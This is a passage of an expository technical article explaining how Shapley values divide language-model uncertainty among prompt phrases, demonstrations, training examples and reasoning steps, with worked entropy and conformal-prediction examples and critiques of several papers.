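# Attributing language-model uncertainty to examples and reasoning steps with Shapley values

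## Language-model uncertainty and the Shapley value

A large language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Uncertainty quantification methods measure how much those answers vary. Uncertainty attribution divides the measured uncertainty among its sources: phrases in the question, worked examples in the prompt, examples in the training data, or single steps of the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. One way to divide it is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants.

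When a model is unsure, people need to know what to change. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, give the example of a prompt in which a man in a suit walks into "the bank" and the user asks whether he went there to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or the side of a river. The user could learn from a single uncertainty score that the answer may be unreliable, but not which phrase to clarify. Similarly, a developer who adds ten worked examples to a prompt and gets more erratic answers can't tell from such a score which examples to change.

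### Entropy

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a model gives answer y with probability p(y), the entropy of its answer distribution is

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over all possible answers and the base-2 logarithm gives a result in bits. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it is largest when all answers are equally likely. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time has about 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly settled before the toss.

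Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) extend the coin example in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*. A friend picks one of the two coins with equal probability and tosses it. For an onlooker who does not know which coin it is, the toss has an entropy of about 0.82 bits. If the friend reveals that it is the biased coin, the entropy drops to 0.08 bits; if it is the fair one, the entropy rises to 1 bit. The average of these two values, 0.54 bits, is the conditional entropy of the toss given the coin, and the drop from 0.82 to 0.54 is the mutual information between toss and coin. Mutual information is never negative, so learning which coin it is cannot raise the entropy on average, even though learning that it is the fair coin does raise it.

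Applying the formula to free text is difficult because one answer can be worded in many ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings, so an entropy over strings would count them as disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore compute entropy over meanings. They sample several answers to the question, put two answers in the same cluster when each logically implies the other, and take the entropy of the cluster probabilities. When the model's token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each cluster replaces its probability. For example, in *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), five samples from a small model on a multiple-choice question were D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.92 bits, the maximum for five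 samples over four options.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy identifies wrong answers. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer is rated more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy scored 0.790 and entropy over strings scored 0.691. The clustering can make mistakes. In one set of samples, some answers gave a full date and others only the year, and the method counted this harmless difference as uncertainty.

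A more basic limit is that entropy measures disagreement among answers, and a model can be consistently wrong. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, asked Google's Gemma 3 27B model for the actor Walter Matthau's first film and got the same wrong title every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. Dividing entropy among its sources can therefore explain why a model's answers vary, but there is no entropy to divide when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

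### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

A language model's answers can vary for at least two reasons, which call for different remedies. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for South Africa's capital and could correctly be told any of three cities, one for each branch of government. Even a perfectly informed model's answers would vary here. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, a term that also covers chance. For example, no further data would help a model predict a fair coin better than 50% (*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey). Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's own ignorance, such as when a question is clear but asks about an obscure fact. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) recommends asking the user for clarification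 in the first case, and hedging, calling a tool or improving the model in the second.

A common way to separate the two is to write out several clarified versions of the question, sample answers to each, and split the entropy:

H(answer) = I(answer; clarification) + average of H(answer | clarification).

The first term is the mutual information between answers and clarifications, or the average entropy removed by clarifying the question. Lee and colleagues call it input-induced uncertainty. The second term is the entropy that remains. Suppose a model names Pretoria, Cape Town and Bloemfontein equally often, which gives an entropy of 1.58 bits. All 1.58 bits are input-induced if the model settles on one city once the user names the branch of government, and none are if it keeps naming the three cities at random.

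The equation doesn't split the uncertainty as cleanly as it suggests, because Nahum and colleagues show that a model's ignorance also affects the first term. A model that had only heard of Pretoria would answer "Pretoria" to every clarified version, and the method would measure no ambiguity in an ambiguous question. A model that is sensitive to rewording can also give different answers to two clarifications with the same meaning, which inflates the term. Which part is called aleatoric and which epistemic depends on the set-up. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of subtraction with an ensemble of models instead of a set of clarified questions, and there the average entropy within each member is the aleatoric part and the difference is the epistemic part. Taparia and colleagues measure three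 sources separately (the phrasing of the prompt, gaps in knowledge, and the randomness of sampling) and warn that these overlap and do not add up to one total. The Shapley value divides any of these quantities exactly, so a flaw in the quantity carries over to the shares.

### Uncertainty sets and coverage

A method can express uncertainty by returning several candidate answers instead of a number. An uncertainty set is a set of candidates built to contain a correct answer with a chosen probability, say 90%. Coverage is the event that the set contains a correct answer. The set may need only one candidate to reach the chosen probability when the model is sure, and more when it is unsure.

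Conformal prediction is a standard technique for building such sets. Azizi's version, leaving aside a step that reweights the scores, starts with a batch of calibration questions with known answers. For each question, it samples answers, clusters them by meaning, and ranks the clusters by their share of the samples. The question's score is the total share of the clusters ranked ahead of the correct one, so it is 0 when the correct answer comes first and approaches 1 when it comes near the end. With 99 calibration questions and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the set includes every cluster for which the clusters ranked ahead of it have a total share no greater than the threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is at or below the threshold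 at least 90% of the time.

That 90% is an average over questions and is not guaranteed for any single one. It also depends on a correct answer appearing among the samples. Azizi notes that if this happens for only 40% of questions, no threshold can reach 90%, because the set can contain only answers the model produced.

Li, Zhao and Huai (2026), in *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models*, set a stricter test for models that write a reasoning trace before the final answer. Their set achieves coverage only if it contains a correct answer together with a valid trace leading to it. They then look for the training examples, and the reasoning steps within those examples, that made coverage possible. Each question is either covered or not, so the amount to divide among them is at most 1 and has no unit.

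### Players, coalitions and the value function

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, whose terms also apply here. A player is a unit that receives a share of the uncertainty. A coalition is a subset of the players that is present while the others are absent. The value function v(S) gives each coalition S a number, such as the amount by which S lowers the entropy of the answer.

The meaning of "absent" depends on the player. A demonstration (a worked example in the prompt) is absent when it is left out, and Xie, Luo and colleagues (2024) value demonstrations this way in *DemoShapley*. Li and colleagues define a coalition's value using a model trained only on the examples in that coalition, so an absent training example is one the model was not trained on. Phrases are harder to remove, because deleting "the bank" from a question destroys the question. Lee and colleagues count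 a phrase as present when a clarifying statement has fixed its meaning and as absent when its meaning is still open.

The choice of v determines what the shares measure. Watson and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome drawn from a bell curve centred at one input, X, with its width set by another, Z. If v is the predicted outcome, X gets all the credit. If v is built from entropy, Z gets a share because it controls how much the outcome varies.

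### The Shapley value

When player i joins coalition S, the value changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This is the player's marginal contribution, and it depends on who is already there: the second of two similar demonstrations adds less than the first. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, deals with this by letting the players arrive in a random order. The Shapley value of player i is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders:

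φ(i) = average over all n! orders of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where n is the number of players and P is the set of players who arrive before i.

One of Shapley's examples uses gloves, where a matched pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. One person owns a left glove, and two others own a right glove each. The three people can arrive in six orders. The left glove completes the pair in four of them, and each right glove completes it in one. The owner of the left glove therefore gets 67 cents, and the other two get about 17 cents each.

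Many orders put the same players ahead of i, and grouping them gives the formula that most papers print. Exactly |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! orders place the members of S before i and everyone else after, so

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

with the sum running over all coalitions S that do not contain i.

The case for this average over any other rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to v(all players) − v(no players).
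- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: a player who never changes the value gets zero.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of their shares in the two.

Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies all of these axioms. Sobolev notes in *Shapley value* that Shapley originally listed three axioms, because his efficiency axiom also covered null players.

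The argument for uniqueness also makes the shares easier to interpret. We take v(no players) to be zero and define a coalition's synergy as its value minus the synergies of all the smaller coalitions inside it. Any game is then a sum of simple games, one for each coalition T, whose value is T's synergy when all of T's members are present and zero otherwise. In each simple game, the null-player axiom gives players outside T zero, symmetry gives T's members equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares sum to T's synergy. By additivity, a player's share in the original game is the sum of its shares in the simple games. The axioms therefore determine every share, and the Shapley value splits each coalition's synergy equally among its members.

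Additivity is the axiom that needs the most defence. It is useful in practice because it makes a player's share of a total over many questions equal the sum of its shares for each question. But someone with a single model and a single question has only one game, and may wonder why a condition on other games should matter. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms still single out the Shapley value when they hold only for the given game's subgames (the games that its smaller groups of players play among themselves) and for sums and differences of these. The axioms fix the shares once someone has chosen v, but they don't establish whether v measures the right thing.

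### Three demonstrations

In an invented example, the prompt can include any combination of three demonstrations, A, B and C. The table gives the entropy of the model's answer for each combination, and v, the reduction from the 2.0 bits of entropy with no demonstrations.

| Demonstrations present | Entropy (bits) | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | 0 |
| A | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 2.2 | −0.2 |
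| A, B | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| A, C | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| B, C | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| A, B, C | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Three players can join in six orders. In the order A, B, C, demonstration A raises v from 0 to 0.8, B raises it to 1.1, and C lowers it to 0.8, so the marginal contributions are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.3. The other orders work the same way.

| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
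| A, C, B | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| B, C, A | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| C, A, B | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.25 |

The Shapley values are 0.70, 0.35 and −0.25 bits. As efficiency requires, they sum to 0.8, the total reduction from all three demonstrations. Every row of the table sums to 0.8 because each order goes from the empty prompt to the full one, so the averages do too. The subset formula gives the same result. For A, the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty prompt, 1/6 each for joining B or C alone, and 1/3 for joining both, so its value is 0.8/3 + 0.6/6 + 0.8/6 + 0.6/3 = 0.70.

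C's negative share means that C adds uncertainty. Adding it always raises the entropy, by 0.2 or 0.3 bits, and the model is less unsure with only A and B in the prompt (0.9 bits) than with all three (1.2 bits). A particular piece of information can make a prediction less certain, as when the onlooker hears that the coin is fair. Lee and colleagues average over the possible clarifications of each phrase, so their shares cannot be negative. C's negative share does not establish that C is a bad demonstration, because if the model had been leaning towards a wrong answer, making it less sure may help. Xie and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by dividing the model's performance on a task instead of its entropy, so a negative value does mark a harmful demonstration. In their tests, which started from ten random demonstrations, performance rose quickly as they removed those with negative values.

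The Shapley values also divide only the 0.8 bits among the demonstrations, not the 1.2 bits of entropy that remain with the full prompt.

The example simplifies practice in two ways. It treats each entropy as exact, but a real entropy would be estimated from a limited number of sampled answers. It also assigns one entropy to each set of demonstrations, although a model's output also depends on their order in the prompt. The order of joining in the table is used only for averaging and doesn't represent prompt order. An analysis of a real prompt has to fix one order or average over random orders, as Xie and colleagues do.

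### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out takes less computation than the Shapley value. It scores each player by how much v falls when only that player is removed from the full set. Without A, v falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so A scores 0.6. B scores 0.2. Without C, v rises to 1.1, so C scores −0.3. The ranking matches that of the Shapley values, but the scores sum to 0.5, which leaves 0.3 of the 0.8 bits unattributed.

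Alone, A, B and C produce 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2 bits. A and B together produce 1.1 bits, which is 0.2 less than the sum of their separate effects, so their synergy is −0.2. Their effects partly overlap. B and C have a synergy of −0.1, and the remaining synergies are zero. The Shapley value splits each of these losses equally between the two players, whereas leave-one-out subtracts the full loss from both and so counts 0.3 bits twice.

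The error can be much larger. If two demonstrations are duplicates, and either one alone lowers the entropy by a full bit, removing one of them changes nothing. Both therefore score zero on leave-one-out, while the Shapley value gives each half a bit. Lee and colleagues find the same effect among phrases. Once the user has said that the man in the suit is a bank robber, "the bank" can hardly be a riverbank, so clarifying it seems to contribute nothing. Complementary players produce the opposite error. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, describe a game worth 1 when everyone takes part and 0 otherwise. Each player's leave-one-out score is 1, so the scores of n players add up to n, even though the game is worth only 1. The Shapley value gives each player 1/n.

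Leave-one-out is still the right measure for a developer deciding whether to delete C from the current prompt. Deleting C will lower the entropy by 0.3 bits, whereas C's Shapley value of −0.25 is an average over prompts that nobody may intend to use. Leave-one-out is also one term of the Shapley value, the one in which a player joins all the others, and it has a weight of only 1/n. It takes n + 1 computations of v, while an exact Shapley calculation takes 2ⁿ.

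## Choosing which measure of uncertainty to divide

The choice of value function can change the shares completely. In the bell-curve example from Watson and colleagues, the inputs X and Z are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The outcome Y is normally distributed with mean X and variance Z². Most Shapley explanations of machine-learning models take v to be the average prediction given the known inputs. If X = 0.8, X gets a share of 0.3, the difference between 0.8 and the average prediction of 0.5, and Z gets nothing.

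Let v instead be the entropy of Y, averaged over the possible values of any absent input. The entropy of this normal distribution is log₂ Z plus a constant, and log₂ Z averages −1.44. If Z = 0.9, log₂ Z is −0.15, so Z's share is −0.15 + 1.44 = 1.29 bits, and Y is harder to predict than usual. If Z = 0.1, its share is −1.88 bits. X gets zero in both cases. The two value functions produce opposite attributions for the same input, and both are valid.

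### Value functions for a single outcome

Watson and colleagues compare several value functions built from information theory. A smaller example of theirs is easier to compute. X and Z are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is 1 with probability 0.3 + 0.4X − 0.2Z. For the input X = 0, Z = 1, that probability is 0.1. Someone who knows neither feature would put it at 0.4, someone who knows only X at 0.2, and someone who knows only Z at 0.3. The value functions score these four predictions differently:

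- **KL divergence** is the average number of extra bits it takes to record outcomes from one distribution using a code designed for another. Here v(S) is minus the divergence between the full prediction and the prediction from the features in S, so it rises to zero as the two converge.
- **Cross entropy** is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the full prediction. That entropy is the same for every coalition and cancels out of every marginal contribution, so the shares are identical to those for KL divergence.
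- **Local conditional entropy** is the entropy of the prediction from the features in S.
- **Averaged entropy** fills in the absent features with their possible values, takes the entropy of the full prediction each time, and averages the results.

| Value function | v(none) | v(X) | v(Z) | v(both) | Share of X | Share of Z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that Y = 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
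| Minus KL divergence (bits) | −0.33 | −0.05 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Local conditional entropy (bits) | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.47 | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.50 |
| Averaged entropy (bits) | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.47 | −0.20 | −0.14 | −0.34 |

The efficiency property of Shapley values determines what each set of shares adds up to. The KL shares add up to the divergence between the full prediction and the prediction that uses no features. The local entropy shares add up to H(Y | x) − H(Y), the change in entropy when the input x becomes known. The averaged entropy shares add up to H(Y | x) − H(Y | X), where H(Y | X) is the average entropy over all inputs when every feature is known. A negative sum in the local version therefore means that the features reduced uncertainty, but in the averaged version it means only that the prediction for this input is less uncertain than average.

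The two versions of entropy differ in whether they average before or after taking the entropy. With no features known, the local version averages the four possible predictions (0.3, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.5) to get 0.4, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The averaged version takes the entropy of each prediction and averages the results to get 0.81 bits. The difference of 0.16 bits is the mutual information between Y and the absent features, and it is zero when every feature is present.

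The averaged version is easier to compute because it only needs predictions for complete inputs, which an ordinary model provides. The local version needs the distribution of Y given part of an input. When Y is continuous, that distribution is a mixture whose entropy usually has no simple formula, and the alternative is to train a separate model for each coalition. But in the first example, the averaged version gives X no credit because its value doesn't affect the spread of Y, while the local version gives it credit because learning X narrows down where Y will fall. A language model accepts a prompt with some demonstrations missing, so an analysis of demonstrations can directly use the entropy of its answers to the shortened prompt.

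Entropy also doesn't depend on which outcome is more likely. If X is 1 instead of 0, learning X alone raises the probability that Y = 1 from 0.4 to 0.6. This reverses the prediction but leaves the entropy at 0.97 bits, so the marginal contribution is zero. Watson and colleagues prove that if a feature contributes zero to a coalition at every possible input, it adds no information about Y beyond the coalition's features. An informative feature can contribute zero at a single input only through an exact cancellation, which almost no distribution produces. But they warn that near-cancellations may be common in noisy data.

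Someone who cares more about errors than doubt can divide the loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This requires known correct answers (labels). Cross entropy needs no labels because it averages the loss over the model's own full prediction, but this treats that prediction as the truth. If the model is confidently wrong, a feature can receive a high cross-entropy share for leading it to the wrong answer.

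### Experiments and a test across inputs

In their experiments, Watson and colleagues used averaged entropy, or the corresponding average of a predicted variance. Their clearest test used simulated data with ten features, where the first five set the variance of the outcome and the other five set its mean. They trained one model on 2,000 examples to predict the mean and a second to predict the size of the first model's errors. On 1,000 test examples, the shares for the mean clustered around zero for the first five features, as did the shares for the variance for the other five. They then trained on 5,000 examples and deleted some feature values at random. With half the values missing, ranking features by the size of their shares still separated relevant from irrelevant ones with a score of 0.682, where guessing would score 0.5.

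They also added noise to one feature in the test data of four standard classification datasets, and that feature received unusually large positive or negative shares. On film reviews, the method highlighted phrases with mixed sentiment, such as "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained". On handwritten digits, the upper loop of a 9 reduced epistemic uncertainty and the odd angle of an 8 increased it, according to the method. These last two results are weaker evidence because the researchers judged them by eye, without knowing the true source of the model's uncertainty. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) find in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* that studies of uncertainty attribution use such different tests that their results are hard to compare.

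A feature can have a large share on one input without mattering in general. To check whether it matters in general, Watson and colleagues propose a split conformal test, which applies the ranking argument behind conformal uncertainty sets to the shares. The user trains the model on half of the data and computes the feature's share for every example in the other half. With 999 examples in the second half and a 90% target, the interval runs from the 50th smallest share to the 950th, and the share for a new example from the same source has at least a 90% chance of falling inside it.

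In the ten-feature simulation, the intervals contained between 89.5% and 90.4% of new shares. For shares of the variance, the interval ran from −0.477 to 1.025 for the fourth feature, which affects the variance, and from −0.041 to 0.057 for the sixth, which does not. Every feature's interval includes zero because these shares measure departures from an average. A relevant feature raises the variance for some inputs and lowers it for others, so a wide interval indicates relevance. A narrow interval around zero suggests that a feature is irrelevant but does not prove it, since the feature could still have a large effect for the 10% of inputs whose shares fall outside it.

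### Outputs that are sequences

A feature can change how the tokens in a language model's answer depend on one another without changing how predictable each token is on its own. Suppose a model names a city, Paris or Tokyo, and then a country, France or Japan. Without further instructions, it picks each independently, with equal probability, so the answer has 2 bits of entropy. An instruction that the city must be in the country leaves each word as unpredictable as before on its own, but the city now determines the country, so the entropy of the whole answer falls to 1 bit.

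Koenen and colleagues define three levels of analysis for such outputs, all based on averaged entropy. The marginal level divides the entropy of each component alone, H(Yₜ | x). The sequential level divides the entropy of each component given the earlier ones, H(Yₜ | Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁, x). The joint level divides the entropy of the whole sequence, H(Y₁, …, Y_T | x). In the invented example, the instruction is the only player, so its share is simply the change that it causes:

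| Level | City | Country | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | n/a |
| Sequential | 0 | −1 bit | n/a |
| Joint | n/a | n/a | −1 bit |

The chain rule of entropy links the sequential and joint levels:

H(Y₁, …, Y_T | x) = H(Y₁ | x) + H(Y₂ | Y₁, x) + … + H(Y_T | Y₁, …, Y_T₋₁, x).

The joint value function is therefore the sum of the sequential ones, so by additivity a player's joint share is the sum of its sequential shares. The instruction's marginal shares are zero, although its joint share is −1 bit. To measure this difference, Koenen and colleagues use the total correlation, which is the sum of the marginal entropies minus the joint entropy. It is zero when the components are independent. A player's share of the total correlation is the sum of its marginal shares minus its joint share. For the instruction, this is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit. The positive sign means the instruction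 makes the two words more dependent on each other.

Their demonstration uses four numerical outputs and four features with known roles. One feature affects only the average forecast and gets zero at all three levels. Another affects only the correlation between outputs. It gets zero at the marginal level but the largest negative share at the sequential level, because on the chosen input it makes the outputs strongly correlated and so easier to predict from one another.

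On real data, they explained forecasts of bicycle rentals in eight two-hour blocks. Whether the day was a working day strongly affected the predicted number of rentals but not the joint uncertainty, while morning temperature and humidity did the reverse. They also compared two models that forecast electricity use with similar accuracy. Dependence between time steps accounted for a much larger part of the attributions for Chronos, a pretrained model, than for DeepAR, which they trained on the electricity data. The size of the difference is uncertain because two ways of estimating entropy from Chronos's samples disagreed substantially. In a separate check of DeepAR, a method that assumed a normal distribution converged to the wrong value when the model's outputs had heavier tails, and became less accurate as the number of samples grew.

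All of these tests concern forecasting models, so applying the levels to text is an extension. Koenen and colleagues mention language models as one source of ordered outputs. The sequential level suits language models well because they already compute a probability for each possible next token. An analyst could sample many beginnings of an answer and average the entropy of the next token. The marginal level makes less sense for text because the third token of one answer may have no counterpart in another. Unlike semantic entropy, all three levels would also count rewording as uncertainty.

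### Sampled answers as players

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, use Shapley values to measure uncertainty, not to trace it to a source. They treat the sampled answers as players and add up their shares to get the uncertainty score. They object that semantic entropy treats all answers with different meanings as equally different. In their example, a model is asked who wrote the "Queen of the Night" aria and usually gives the correct answer, Mozart. If its occasional wrong answer is Beethoven, it has at least named a composer, but Leonardo da Vinci suggests it may not have understood the question. They want the uncertainty score to be higher when the wrong answer is Leonardo.

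Their method samples n answers and uses a separate model to estimate the probability that each answer implies each other one. For each pair, it averages the probabilities in the two directions to get a similarity C, and converts this to a correlation of 0.5 × exp(−(1 − C)²/2). The correlation is 0.50 when two answers certainly imply each other and 0.30 when neither implies the other at all. The method then treats the answers as normally distributed variables with these correlations. Their joint entropy in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) is

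h = ½ ln[(2πe)ⁿ det R],

where R is the matrix of correlations and det R is its determinant, which shrinks as the answers become more alike.

Zhu and colleagues reject the joint entropy h as a measure of uncertainty because two almost perfectly correlated answers would push the determinant towards zero and h towards minus infinity, however varied the other answers were. Instead, they compute each answer's Shapley value with h as the value function and add up the values. But by the efficiency property of Shapley values, that sum is h(all answers) − h(no answers). If the entropy of an empty set is zero, the new score equals the joint entropy, and any other convention only shifts it by a constant. The paper states that joint entropy violates two desirable properties and that Shapley uncertainty satisfies both, which cannot be true if the two measures are equal.

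Weighting each share by the likelihood of its answer would break this equality. According to the caption of the Mozart example, the method takes likelihood into account, but the last step of the paper's algorithm applies the unweighted equations, and the appendix adds no weighting. Those equations also do not produce the example's scores, 0.40 with Beethoven and 0.51 with da Vinci. They give 3.96 and 4.05 nats if the similarities go through the conversion above. Without the conversion, the two versions of Mozart's name have a correlation of 1 and the score is minus infinity. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) mentions related measures that combine a similarity matrix with response probabilities, so weighting is possible, but it would define a different score.

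The cap of 0.5 on the correlations, not the Shapley step, prevents the infinite values. The cap also compresses the scale. Ten identical answers score 11.9 nats and ten unrelated ones score 13.2, so a model that always gives the same answer still gets a high uncertainty score. The score also grows with the number of samples, so it can only be used to compare questions with the same number of samples. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) proposes a measure that also uses graded similarities but is zero when the model always gives the same answer. It scales the similarity matrix so that its diagonal sums to 1, then takes the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues.

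The joint entropy can still help rank questions, even though the Shapley calculation adds nothing to it. *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithm of a similar determinant without a Shapley step. On a benchmark in which half of the questions are ambiguous, this measure classified 58.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.2% for semantic entropy.

Zhu and colleagues had mixed results. They measured how well each uncertainty score separates correct answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across six combinations of model and dataset covering conversation and translation, their score averaged 0.755 and semantic entropy averaged 0.582. Across 24 other combinations, their score did better in only 12, and both averaged 0.797.

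The individual shares do little to explain why a model is uncertain. In the da Vinci case, the equations give 1.38 nats to da Vinci and 1.33 to each version of Mozart's name, so the odd answer's share is only slightly larger. But a sampled answer is a result of the model's uncertainty, so finding the odd one does not show what caused that uncertainty.

### Comparing the measures

Two other value functions come from work on language models. Lee and colleagues divide the mutual information between answers and clarifications of the question, and Li, Zhao and Huai divide coverage. The table compares these with the measures above. Where the table lists token probabilities, a classifier's output probabilities also work.

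| Measure | What it needs | What a positive share means | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | Model predictions | The player raises the predicted value | To explain the prediction, not its uncertainty |
| Loss | Labels and token probabilities | The player makes the correct answer less probable | To find sources of error when correct answers are known |
| KL divergence or cross entropy | Token probabilities | The player brings the prediction closer to the full one | To explain the whole predicted distribution without labels |
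| Local conditional entropy | Token probabilities or repeated samples for partial inputs | The player makes the answer more uncertain | To analyse prompts with removable parts, such as demonstrations |
| Averaged entropy | Token probabilities or repeated samples for complete inputs | The player makes this input more uncertain than average | To explain why one input is unusually uncertain |
| Sequential or joint entropy | Token probabilities and sampled sequences, or many samples alone | The player adds uncertainty at one position or across the sequence | To analyse forecasts and, as an untested extension, text |
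| Total correlation | The same as for joint entropy, plus marginal entropies | The player makes parts of the output more dependent on one another | To find effects that an analysis of single components misses |
| Mutual information with clarifications | Repeated samples for each clarification | Clarifying the phrase reduces uncertainty | To decide which part of an ambiguous question to clarify |
| Coverage | Labels, repeated samples and a calibration set | The player makes the uncertainty set more likely to contain a correct answer | To trace successful coverage to training examples |
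| Joint entropy of answer similarities | Repeated samples and a model that compares them | The answer adds to the spread of the sample | To rank questions by uncertainty, not to find its source |

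## Tracing coverage to training examples and then to their reasoning steps

Li and colleagues divide coverage of a test question in two stages, first among the training examples and then among the reasoning steps inside the examples they select. In both stages, they repeatedly train a model on part of the data, build an uncertainty set for the test question, and check whether the set covers it.

### Building the uncertainty set

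Every item in the data has an image, a question, a reference reasoning trace and a correct answer. To build a set for a question, a procedure called Conformal Reasoning-Answer Prediction (CoRAP) samples responses from the model one at a time. Each response consists of a trace and a final answer. Three scores, all computed from the model's own token probabilities, determine which responses enter the set and when sampling stops:

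- **Sequence quality**, Q, is the average log-probability per token of the whole response.
- **Set confidence**, F, is the highest Q of any response in the set so far.
- **Answer quality**, A, is the probability of the final answer given the image, the question and the trace before it.

Each score has a threshold. The procedure discards a response if its Q is below λ₁, and otherwise adds it to the set. Sampling stops when the response with the highest Q in the set has a Q of at least λ₂ and an A of at least λ₃, or after 16 responses. In an invented example, the thresholds are λ₁ = −1.0, λ₂ = −0.5 and λ₃ = 0.9:

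| Response | Q | A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3 | 0.97 | Discard, because Q is below −1.0 |
| 2 | −0.7 | 0.95 | Add, and continue because the highest Q is below −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.60 | Add, and continue because A is below 0.9 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.93 | Add, and stop |

The final set contains responses 2, 3 and 4.

The loop adapts the method in *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023), which also has three thresholds. One rejects low-quality responses, one rejects responses too similar to those already in the set, and one stops the sampling. Li and colleagues drop the similarity threshold and add the one for answer quality. Their sets can therefore contain several wordings of the same answer, so the size of a set can exceed the number of different answers in it.

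Li and colleagues describe answer quality as a check that the trace supports the answer. It measures how confidently the model gives the answer after the trace, not whether the trace is right. In an example from *Reason-RFT* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a model must count the objects left in a picture after all the spheres are removed. Its trace lists eight of the nine objects, subtracts three spheres and concludes that five are left. After that trace, "5" is almost certain to be the final answer, so A would be close to 1 even though the model miscounted. Answer quality affects only when sampling stops and doesn't remove a response from the set.

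### What counts as coverage

The loss L for a question is 0 if at least one response in the set has both the correct final answer and an acceptable trace, and 1 otherwise. The same response must meet both requirements, so a set whose only correct answer comes with an unacceptable trace has a loss of 1, even if another response has an acceptable trace.

Li and colleagues accept a trace as valid if its ROUGE-L score against the reference trace is above 0.2, which is a much weaker test than the word "valid" suggests. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. Suppose the reference trace is "There are 9 objects. 3 are spheres. 9 − 3 = 6." A model writes "There are 8 objects. 2 are spheres. 8 − 2 = 6." Both of its counts are wrong, but the errors cancel out and the answer is still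 right. Ignoring punctuation and symbols, each text has ten words and numbers, and six of them match in order, so the score is 0.6 and the response passes both tests.

Quach and colleagues also used ROUGE-L, with cut-offs of 0.35 for news summaries and 0.4 for single sentences, which they chose by checking examples by hand. Word overlap suits summaries better than reasoning. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* that a step in an argument can be judged only in the context of the steps before it. ROUGE-L doesn't judge steps this way. Li and colleagues note that another verifier could replace it. This would leave the rest of their method unchanged, but it could change which questions count as covered, and therefore the Shapley values.

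The earlier method of Quach and colleagues accepts any yes-or-no test of a response. Using "the trace is acceptable and the answer is correct" as that test would give the same kind of guarantee as the paper's method. The paper presents this joint requirement as its main advance over earlier methods, including theirs, but the earlier method already allows it, so the new parts of the set-building procedure are the choice of test and the stopping rule based on answer quality.

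### Choosing the thresholds

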